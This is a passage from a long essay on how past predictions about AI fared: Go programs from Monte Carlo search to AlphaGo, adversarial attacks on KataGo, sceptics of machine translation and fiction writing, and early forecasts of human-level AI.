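Here n is the number of random games through that move, w is the number of those games won, N is the total number of games from the position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1, move A has won 73 games out of 100, and move B has won 5 out of 10. Then A gets 0.73 + 0.22 = 0.95 and B gets 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next despite its worse record. Each further game shrinks B's bonus, and if B keeps losing, the program goes back to A. The program ends up spending most of its random games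 on a few good moves, which makes having 250 possible moves less of a problem.

These programs also improved when they ran on more processors, whereas earlier Go programs typically did not. Kocsis was too optimistic when he concluded, in a news report reprinted in Infotechnic's *Algorithm helps computers beat humans at Go* (2007), that "we are not far" from professional level. Kelly was also too optimistic in 2008, when he declared the Go fans wrong because a program called MoGo had beaten a professional. MoGo had started with a nine-stone handicap, an enormous advantage. In 2009 a program called Fuego beat a top professional on even terms, but on a small 9-by-9 board.

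In 2014 the best programs still needed a four-stone head start against professionals on the full board. They evaluated positions using simulated random games, which were only a rough guide to what would happen between good players because random players don't defend their groups properly. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that progress had slowed but believed that programs would "eventually" match the grandmasters, without giving a date. When Coulom was asked that spring when a machine would win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like to make predictions. A machine did so about a year and a half later.

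### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal connections. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network, one for each of the old obstacles.

The policy network deals with the number of moves. It gives every legal move in a position a probability, and the search spends most of its time on the moves that the network rates highly. DeepMind trained the network to predict experts' moves, using about 30 million moves from games between strong players, and then improved it by having it play against itself. In *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007), a mailing-list discussion of Hsu's plans, a Go programmer had already asked whether software that predicted professional moves could narrow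 the search tree.

AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned to do this from positions in games that AlphaGo played against itself, and from the results of those games. During a search, AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game. The value network is the evaluation function that programmers had been unable to write. They never had to define a living group, because the network learned from the results which arrangements of stones tend to win. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2014 that it was best to skip evaluation entirely, which was good advice until an evaluation could be learned from data.

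David Levy, who had won his bet on chess, missed the same possibility. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994, and then repeatedly said that champion level would take until about 2035. He explains in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he thought programmers could not give strong players' knowledge to a machine because the players cannot put it into words. "Well, I was wrong," he writes, and blames his failure to foresee that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would take up Go. But he also overlooked that the players' knowledge was in their moves, so a program could learn from the moves without anyone explaining them.

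In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 on the full board without a handicap. It had already won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In the match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, the opposite of what Hsu had planned. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Fotland called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Neither the networks nor the tree search was new, but DeepMind had found a way to combine them.

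In February, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). He had studied the October games, judged the program slightly weaker than himself, and thought it had not had time to improve. He also said that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess. Fotland and Schaeffer also expected him to win. The day before the match, after someone had explained the algorithm to him, Lee Sedol was less sure of a clean sweep, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* quotes him as doubting that AI could match human intuition yet.

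AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016, the score Lee had predicted in his own favour. He may well have judged the October games correctly, but he underestimated how much a program could improve in five months.

In a follow-up article that Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut conceded that he had been "way off, clearly". The article's author had written in 1997 that a computer's victory at Go would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", but after the match he no longer thought so. Melanie Mitchell pointed out to him that AlphaGo needed millions of examples and could not transfer what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules. The 1997 test assumed that only something like general human intuition could win at Go. AlphaGo was evidence against that assumption, which is a reason to drop the test, though some readers will call that moving the goalposts.

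### The attacks on KataGo

Programs have since become much stronger, and the best one that anyone can download is KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beats KataGo but is so weak that amateurs can beat it. This attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only what beat that opponent. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Amateurs can easily learn to spot the danger.

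KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. This almost completely stopped the original attacker, which won none of 400 games against the updated program at a moderate amount of search. But the attacker started winning again after the researchers trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

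| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 1 (in effect no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
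| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 search steps, so all but the first of these results are against very strong settings. The 91 percent result came from a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table all use rings, and a human expert could carry out several of them by hand.

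The defences cut the attackers' success rate against KataGo itself from 97 percent to around half, and even that took the attackers more computing power. Any fixed attack was easy to defend against, but newly trained attackers kept finding variants. *ResTNet* (2024), which mixes the older type of network with a transformer, greatly reduces the success of the ring attack from an average of about 70 percent, but a known attacker is easier to resist than a newly trained one. KataGo moved its main training run to transformers in August 2026. They are stronger players, but the 78 percent in the table gives little reason to think that the switch alone will solve the problem.

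Machines are far ahead of people in ordinary Go play. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had expected a wider gap and thought a human might need six stones.

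Hut's and Levy's forecasts were about beating people at Go, so the attacks on KataGo don't make them right. The attacks do undermine the idea that a program which beats every champion must understand everything a champion understands. As of 2024, KataGo could still lose a game by misjudging a shape that a beginner can learn to handle in a short lesson.

### What Go adds to chess

Go sceptics were right about the limits of the existing method, chess-style search, whereas chess sceptics such as Levy had underestimated it. Faster search of that kind would not have beaten Lee in 2016, and Fotland was right to say that programmers needed something else.

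The mistake was to assume that because no existing method would work, success was a long way off. Forecasters can extend a trend in computing speed, but there is no such trend for the arrival of new ideas. Good had suggested a learning program in 1965, and Reiss had thought of learning from professional games in 2002, so the general approach was already known. Yet Coulom, who had made the previous breakthrough himself, expected to wait about ten years when the next one was less than two years away.

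## Writing: the predictions and how far they have failed

In 1949, eight years before Simon's forecast about chess, the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson proposed writing as a test for machines. He said in a lecture that nobody could call a machine the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and not by putting symbols together by chance. The machine had to "not only write it but know that it had written it". Jefferson also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

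Jefferson claimed that machines would never feel, though his words sound like a prediction that they would never write poetry. A machine that wrote excellent sonnets but felt nothing would not have refuted his claim.

Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography* credits Jefferson's lecture with prompting Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator puts written questions to a machine and a person to try to tell which is which. To answer Jefferson, he imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner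 objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this well.

Turing also argued that if only feeling counts, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. He expected most people to drop Jefferson's argument rather than doubt their neighbours' minds. But Jefferson could have replied that people have a reason to credit their neighbours with feelings that doesn't depend on conversation, because their neighbours have brains like their own. Turing's examination is a good test of whether a machine can discuss a poem, but it cannot show that the machine felt anything while writing it.

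### Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus on translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952. By his own account, he was then probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote that translating a novel well takes imagination and some original creative ability. Time's *Science* pages reported that he had given up all hope of a machine doing it acceptably and was aiming at technical prose instead.

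By 1960 Bar-Hillel thought that machines could not translate even technical prose well without a human editor. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) rests on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story then says, "The box was in the pen." Any competent reader knows that this pen is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work that out. Readers use their knowledge of the rough sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which the machine's dictionary and grammar did not contain.

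His colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because in a sense people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer them when needed. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might conceivably do the same, but objected that nobody had a serious proposal for how. So he had shown that nobody in 1960 knew how to write such a program, but not that it was impossible to write one.

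Bar-Hillel was also unclear about how long the barrier would last. In the demonstration he mostly wrote about the foreseeable future, but in the survey he attached it to, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he called the goal unattainable "altogether". In *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He had left an exception in the survey for machines that could learn in some sophisticated way, but two years later he called speculation about using such machines for translation premature.

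In 1965, Dreyfus borrowed the example of the pen and added an argument about goals. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Listeners understand the phrase correctly because they know what the speaker is trying to do. Dreyfus argued that a computer could use this knowledge only if someone turned it into strict rules, and that people don't follow strict rules when they use language. He therefore listed translation among the activities for which no kind of program was suitable.

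He also considered whether a machine could learn a language instead, and decided that it could not. If someone points at a table and says "brown", a child can't tell whether the word means the colour, the shape or the table's name, unless the child already shares some of the speaker's goals and interests. In his view, learning therefore requires human abilities that machines lack.

### A story in under 500 words

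In 1989, Kasparov asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord turned the question into a contest. In MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998), he proposed giving a computer and a master storyteller the same opening sentence, in which a man called Gregor wakes to find that his abdomen is as hard as a shell and he has a tentacle for a right arm. Each then writes a story, and the machine wins if a judge can't tell which one it wrote.

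Bringsjord thought that a contest without a length limit would "seal the machine's defeat for centuries to come". To give the other side a chance, he limited the stories to fewer than 500 words, but he predicted that computers would never beat human storytellers even at that length. He argued that writing a compelling story requires understanding the characters' inner lives, that this takes conscious experience, and that no machine will ever have it.

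Jefferson had demanded feeling as well as a sonnet, so no sonnet could prove him wrong. Bringsjord claimed that a lack of feeling would show in the writing, which made his prediction much easier to test. He relied on two premises, that good stories require consciousness and that machines can't have it. A machine that wins his contest refutes at least one of them, but the contest can't settle which.

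His pessimism came from experience, and it was reasonable for a program built like Brutus.1, which wrote very short stories about betrayal. He and his colleagues had spent seven years and about three-quarters of a million dollars building it, and they had first had to devise a mathematical definition of betrayal. Brutus.1 had information about professors and dissertations but none about insect anatomy, so it could not have handled the sentence about Gregor. To compete, it would also have needed to understand revenge, jealousy, unrequited love and the other great literary themes.

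### How a language model writes

Today's writing programs are large language models, and nobody gives them a definition of betrayal. They work roughly as follows.

1. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, takes the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. During training, the network goes through an enormous amount of human writing and predicts each next token. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If p was 1/2, the penalty is 0.69, and if p was 1/100, it is 4.6. The training program keeps adjusting the numbers slightly to make the penalties smaller.
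3. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.
4. A model with only this training continues a text but often fails to do what a user asks. Developers therefore have people compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the model so that it produces answers that the second network scores highly.

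AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict an expert's next move in much the same way. Developers also train current models in other ways, but prediction is what bypassed the old arguments.

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Bringsjord all assumed that a person would have to spell out a machine's knowledge of the world as facts, rules or definitions. No one programs a language model with the fact that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. A network predicts stories about toys and playpens better if its numerical weights reflect such facts, so training tends to adjust the weights to reflect them. Current models interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly.

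Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, find the same gap in Dreyfus's reasoning about chess. He considered exhaustive search, mathematical shortcuts and explicit rules of thumb, but overlooked programs that use records of what skilled people have done. Deep Blue was partly such a program. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games, and when a position from one of them came up, it gave a bonus to moves that strong players had made there successfully. Nobody had to extract a general rule from those games. Martin and Williams see a similarity between this technique and today's text generators.

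Dreyfus had also said that progress on language would require an entirely different sort of computer. Neural networks are very different from the programs he criticised, but they run on digital computers, so his verdict on translation was still wrong. His argument about the child and the table may still be right about how children learn, but it fails for machines because a language model can learn to use "brown" from millions of sentences containing the word, without anyone pointing at anything.

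The mathematician Warren Weaver came closer to the truth in 1949, when he suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel called this a prejudice, arguing that the surrounding words help only a reader who already knows about the world. He was right that context alone isn't enough, but machines later got much of the missing knowledge from other text.

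One of Bar-Hillel's warnings still applies. In his 1960 survey, he opposed programs that choose the most frequent translation of a word and produce a smooth text that is, say, 95 percent correct. He warned that readers would have few clues to where the errors were and might act on the mistranslations. Language models use far subtler statistics than the word counts he had in mind, but they can also state falsehoods as fluently as facts.

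### Blind comparisons

OpenAI's GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs in 2019, and since then many critics have complained more about how badly machines write than about whether they can write at all. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) collects several of these complaints. Researchers found clichés, purple prose and unnecessary explanation. The novelist Vauhini Vara called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", and said that great characters and great plots are none of these things. Earlier studies had concluded that prompting alone, meaning written instructions with no extra training, could not get AI to match professionally trained writers in literary fiction. Most of these claims are about particular systems or one way of using them, so a different method could succeed without contradicting them.

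Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of them candidates for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in the field. For each of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

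Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn each description back into the excerpt. They excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating from the training.

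The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The two groups made 10,920 choices in total, each about either quality or closeness to the author's style.

| Readers and question | Chose the AI passage, prompting only | Chose the AI passage, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
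| MFA-trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than they are. An odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. For trained writers judging the quality of fine-tuned AI, it is 1.87. If readers choose the AI passage 58 times out of 100, the odds ratio is 58/42 divided by 42/58, or about 1.9. The table's percentages for prompting come from reversing this calculation.

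In the prompting condition, other writers strongly preferred the human writers' work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with 131 general readers, so it should not count as a second, independent result. It reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of cases, which is higher than the table suggests because three experts judged each pair and the majority decided.

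Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, though the margin on quality was modest. It also removed most of the signs of AI writing. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. This suggests that the clichés are a feature of particular models rather than a limit on what next-token prediction can produce. Having more published work by an author did not seem to make the imitations noticeably better.

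The experiment comes close to Bringsjord's contest, with a limit of 450 words instead of almost 500. But the human opponents were talented early-career writers, not masters, and they were imitating other authors. The researchers did not compare the AI passages with the original authors' own, because readers might have recognised those. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, which readers compared with all three human versions, so the result rests on 30 AI passages. The experiment is still strong evidence against the claim that a machine's lack of feeling must show in even a very short piece of prose.

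General readers preferred even the prompted AI passages on quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that these readers mostly praised flow, clarity and text that was easy to follow, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. In poetry, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that readers could not tell AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI's poems more favourably, a result that *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers, and the margin was small.

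All three models in the prose experiment are several generations old, so the experts' poor opinion of prompted AI is weak evidence about what current models can do with the same instructions.

### Whole books

A 450-word passage can't show whether a writer can plant a clue in chapter two and use it in chapter twenty. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that a language model could not yet balance coherence, thematic consistency and plot development over thousands of words without help, though they thought it was "merely a matter of time" before one could.

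Researchers still treat length as a problem in 2026. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5, a model from August 2025, wrote opening chapters of about 5,000 words for novels that might compete for a literary prize. The researchers chose chapters over whole novels partly because of cost and partly because very long outputs tend to lose coherence. They added that quality beyond 30,000 tokens (somewhat over 20,000 English words) was improving rapidly. A typical book has 50,000 to 80,000 words. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) addresses the problem by tracking the state of the story, and cites another paper from the same year on "consistency bugs" in long AI-written stories.

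A writer can get round the problem by planning the plot, having a model draft one scene at a time, and correcting the contradictions. Companies such as Sudowrite sell tools for this, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that AI-generated books have become popular on Amazon's Kindle store. They put the cost of 100,000 words of raw text from a fine-tuned model at $25 to $276, while the writers in their study would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The AI figure excludes the human work of turning that text into a publishable novel, which may be most of the job.

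This also makes it hard to say when a machine has written a book. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta and Antoniak, 2026) cites a March 2026 *New York Times* report that a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, was cancelled over suspected AI use. Even if the suspicion was correct, nobody could use the book to refute a claim about the limits of machine novelists without knowing how much of it a person had planned, chosen and rewritten.

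Bringsjord's prediction about stories of unlimited length has therefore held up better than his prediction about short ones. But he expected it to hold for centuries, and he said that nobody would know where to begin building a machine that could write at that length. Less than thirty years later, researchers have clearly begun, since they are working on consistency errors in long drafts.

### Fluency, quality, originality and feeling

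When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, both sides accepted the score. Translation has no such score. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1962 that a calculation is either correct or incorrect, but that he knew of no serious way to measure how much better one translation is than another. Stories lack such a measure too, so whether the claim that machines can't write has failed depends on what the person making it meant by "write".

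Machines now produce fluent, grammatical prose that fits its context, which refutes the claim that they never would. They can tell which sense of "pen" Bar-Hillel's example intends, and they can interpret an instruction like "stand near me" when the situation is clear. His stronger claim, that machine translation will never approach the work of qualified translators, is harder to settle for every language and every kind of text. But approaching their work requires less than matching it, and he believed that computers could not possibly have the background knowledge they would need even for that.

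Claims about quality have failed for short passages, if the standard is what trained writers prefer in a blind comparison with their peers' work. They remain disputed for novels and for comparisons with the best authors. More experiments may not end the dispute, because readers disagree so much that a critic who says machines will never write *well* can always prefer a different set of judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement about the quality of the prompted passages on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among trained writers.

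An older objection is that machines can't be original. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. That is a fair answer to the claim that machines can only repeat what people put into them. It doesn't show that they are as inventive as good novelists, and neither does the experiment with the 50 authors, because the style and the events came from someone else.

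The evidence on invention currently favours people. *The AI Fiction Paradox* cites one study that found little variety in language models' plots and another that found that AI-generated stories favour stability over change. A reader of a single story might not notice either problem. A model could write a thousand stories that each seem fresh but are all variations on a few plots, so a test of originality has to compare many stories. Better models may well pass such a test, but success with short imitations is no reason to assume that models already have.

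No text could refute Jefferson's claim about feeling, because neither a moving sonnet nor a good answer in Turing's examination would show whether the machine felt anything. Turing suspected that many claims that "a machine will never do X" are disguised forms of this one. He wrote that when someone explains how a machine could do X, the sceptic finds the method too mechanical to count.

A few weeks after the prose experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the writers which passages had come from AI and interviewed 21 of them. Some questioned their own judgement or their criteria for good writing. Others decided that the process and intention behind writing matter more than the quality of the result. That is a good reason for people to keep writing books and reading each other's, but it is no longer a prediction about machine prose.

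## How often predictions about AI have been right, in both directions

Kasparov, Hofstadter and Bringsjord all expected too little of machines. Others, including some of the best AI researchers of their day, expected far too much. Anyone who judges today's claims by past ones has to count both kinds of error carefully, because some of the most famous quotations are misleading and some forecasts could so far have been proved wrong in only one direction.

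### Forecasts of human-level AI, 1957 to 1970

In the 1957 talk in which he forecast a computer chess champion, Simon also said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave a date in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early predictions for Open Philanthropy, thinks later writers make too much of the 1960 prediction. Simon followed it with a list of the work that people would keep, such as handling rough and unpredictable surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon meant machines as capable as people.

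The context softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. He was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people can keep jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or mend two pipes in an hour, and a person can do one of either. To mend a pipe, the machine gives up the time to write five reports and the person gives up the time to write one, so it makes sense to leave the pipes to the person. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have work. But his sentence begins with "technologically", and its claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980 was wrong.

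I. J. Good, whose ideas about Go held up well, was much less accurate about human-level AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would start improving their own design and take over the hardest problems in science. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that a machine far cleverer than any human would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. All four forecasts were too early. Good learned from the lack of progress and postponed his central date by 16 years between 1962 and 1970, but that wasn't nearly enough.

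The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. A computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess that decade, but it could not discuss the game.

An even bolder forecast that people often attribute to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time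 with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or badly out of context. The article misspells the name of the robot it is about and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also says that the robot could explore the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said he had really agreed with John McCarthy at the time that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of this claim is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. His 1967 forecast is more reliable evidence of his optimism, and it predicted intelligent machines within a generation, not within three to eight years.

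Other leading scientists were more careful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component does a job that anyone can easily describe. That is a good description of the neural networks that later did both. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When Minsky offered some optimistic bets at a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait to collect, and whether he would live that long.

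Shannon and Pierce gave no dates, so they don't appear in any tally of forecasts. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical researchers generally had less reason to write about the subject. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A survey gets round this problem by asking everyone the same question. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later still. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

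The poll took place in 1972, so the first group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022. Well over half of the respondents were too optimistic. But the largest group expected to wait more than 50 years and may yet be right. Simon and Minsky were not typical of their field, at least in 1972, after some of the early hopes had faded. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could only record opinions.

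Few experts discussed human-level AI as a realistic prospect in the following years, and Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005. A second wave of excitement about AI came in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said there was no need to train more radiologists. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* recalls that he compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff. He expected AI to take over reading scans in about five years. According to a slightly paraphrased quotation in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he allowed that it might take ten.

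The forecast will be ten years old in November 2026, and in July 2026 demand for radiologists was still growing fast. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now has more than 400 radiologists, up from about 260. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake in an interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026). One was that demand for health care is elastic. When AI helps radiologists read scans faster, each scan costs less, so doctors order more of them. The other was that he "didn't know enough about radiologists". His idea of the job came from a former student, a doctor who didn't much like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Other radiologists also have duties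 such as discussing treatment with patients.

These are good explanations of why the profession survived, but they don't fully explain why the forecast failed. Hinton says he predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans. If AI read all the scans, having more scans would not keep radiologists reading them. On this point, he says only that the change is happening much more slowly than he predicted. Regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, and he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

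Hinton's forecast is evidence that AI researchers can misjudge a job they have never done. It is weaker evidence that they overestimate AI, though it is often cited for that. A forecast about employment depends on what AI can do, but also on what the work involves, what customers will pay for and what regulators allow.

### The database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to use a larger collection of predictions instead of anecdotes. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

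He and Sotala then checked two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first, that forecasters predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, was false, though Kevin Kelly had turned it into a "law" in 2007. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, had some truth in it. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

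The study became known for a different finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This finding came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for predictions based on "expert authority", which roughly meant that an expert had given a gut feeling without further reasons or that someone else had relied on experts. That column contained 62 predictions, the same number that the study had attributed to experts.

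As a result, experts who explained their reasoning were counted among the non-experts. I. J. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was in the expert group. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results using four groups.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
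|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Judging by the percentages, the groups contained only about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so one or two people could change the percentages noticeably. But the groups do look different, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, shows a similar pattern. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who think AGI is close may be more likely to choose it as their field.

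This shows that experts give different answers, not that they are more accurate. Nobody will know whose answers were best until human-level AI arrives. Until then, a forecast of its arrival can be proved wrong only if it was too early. A prediction of 2100 may be badly wrong, but no one could have counted it as a failure in 2012. So the 15 failed predictions, all of which were too early, are weak evidence that forecasters as a whole are too optimistic.

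There is better evidence that the pioneers were optimistic. The cleaned-up data contains six predictions from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64. Later predictions look much the same whether they were made before or after 2000.

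AI Impacts also compared public predictions with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, survey respondents gave clearly later dates, and the overall difference was about a decade. People with exciting forecasts are presumably more eager to publish them, so a collection of quotations will make experts look more optimistic than they are.

### Milestones in two surveys

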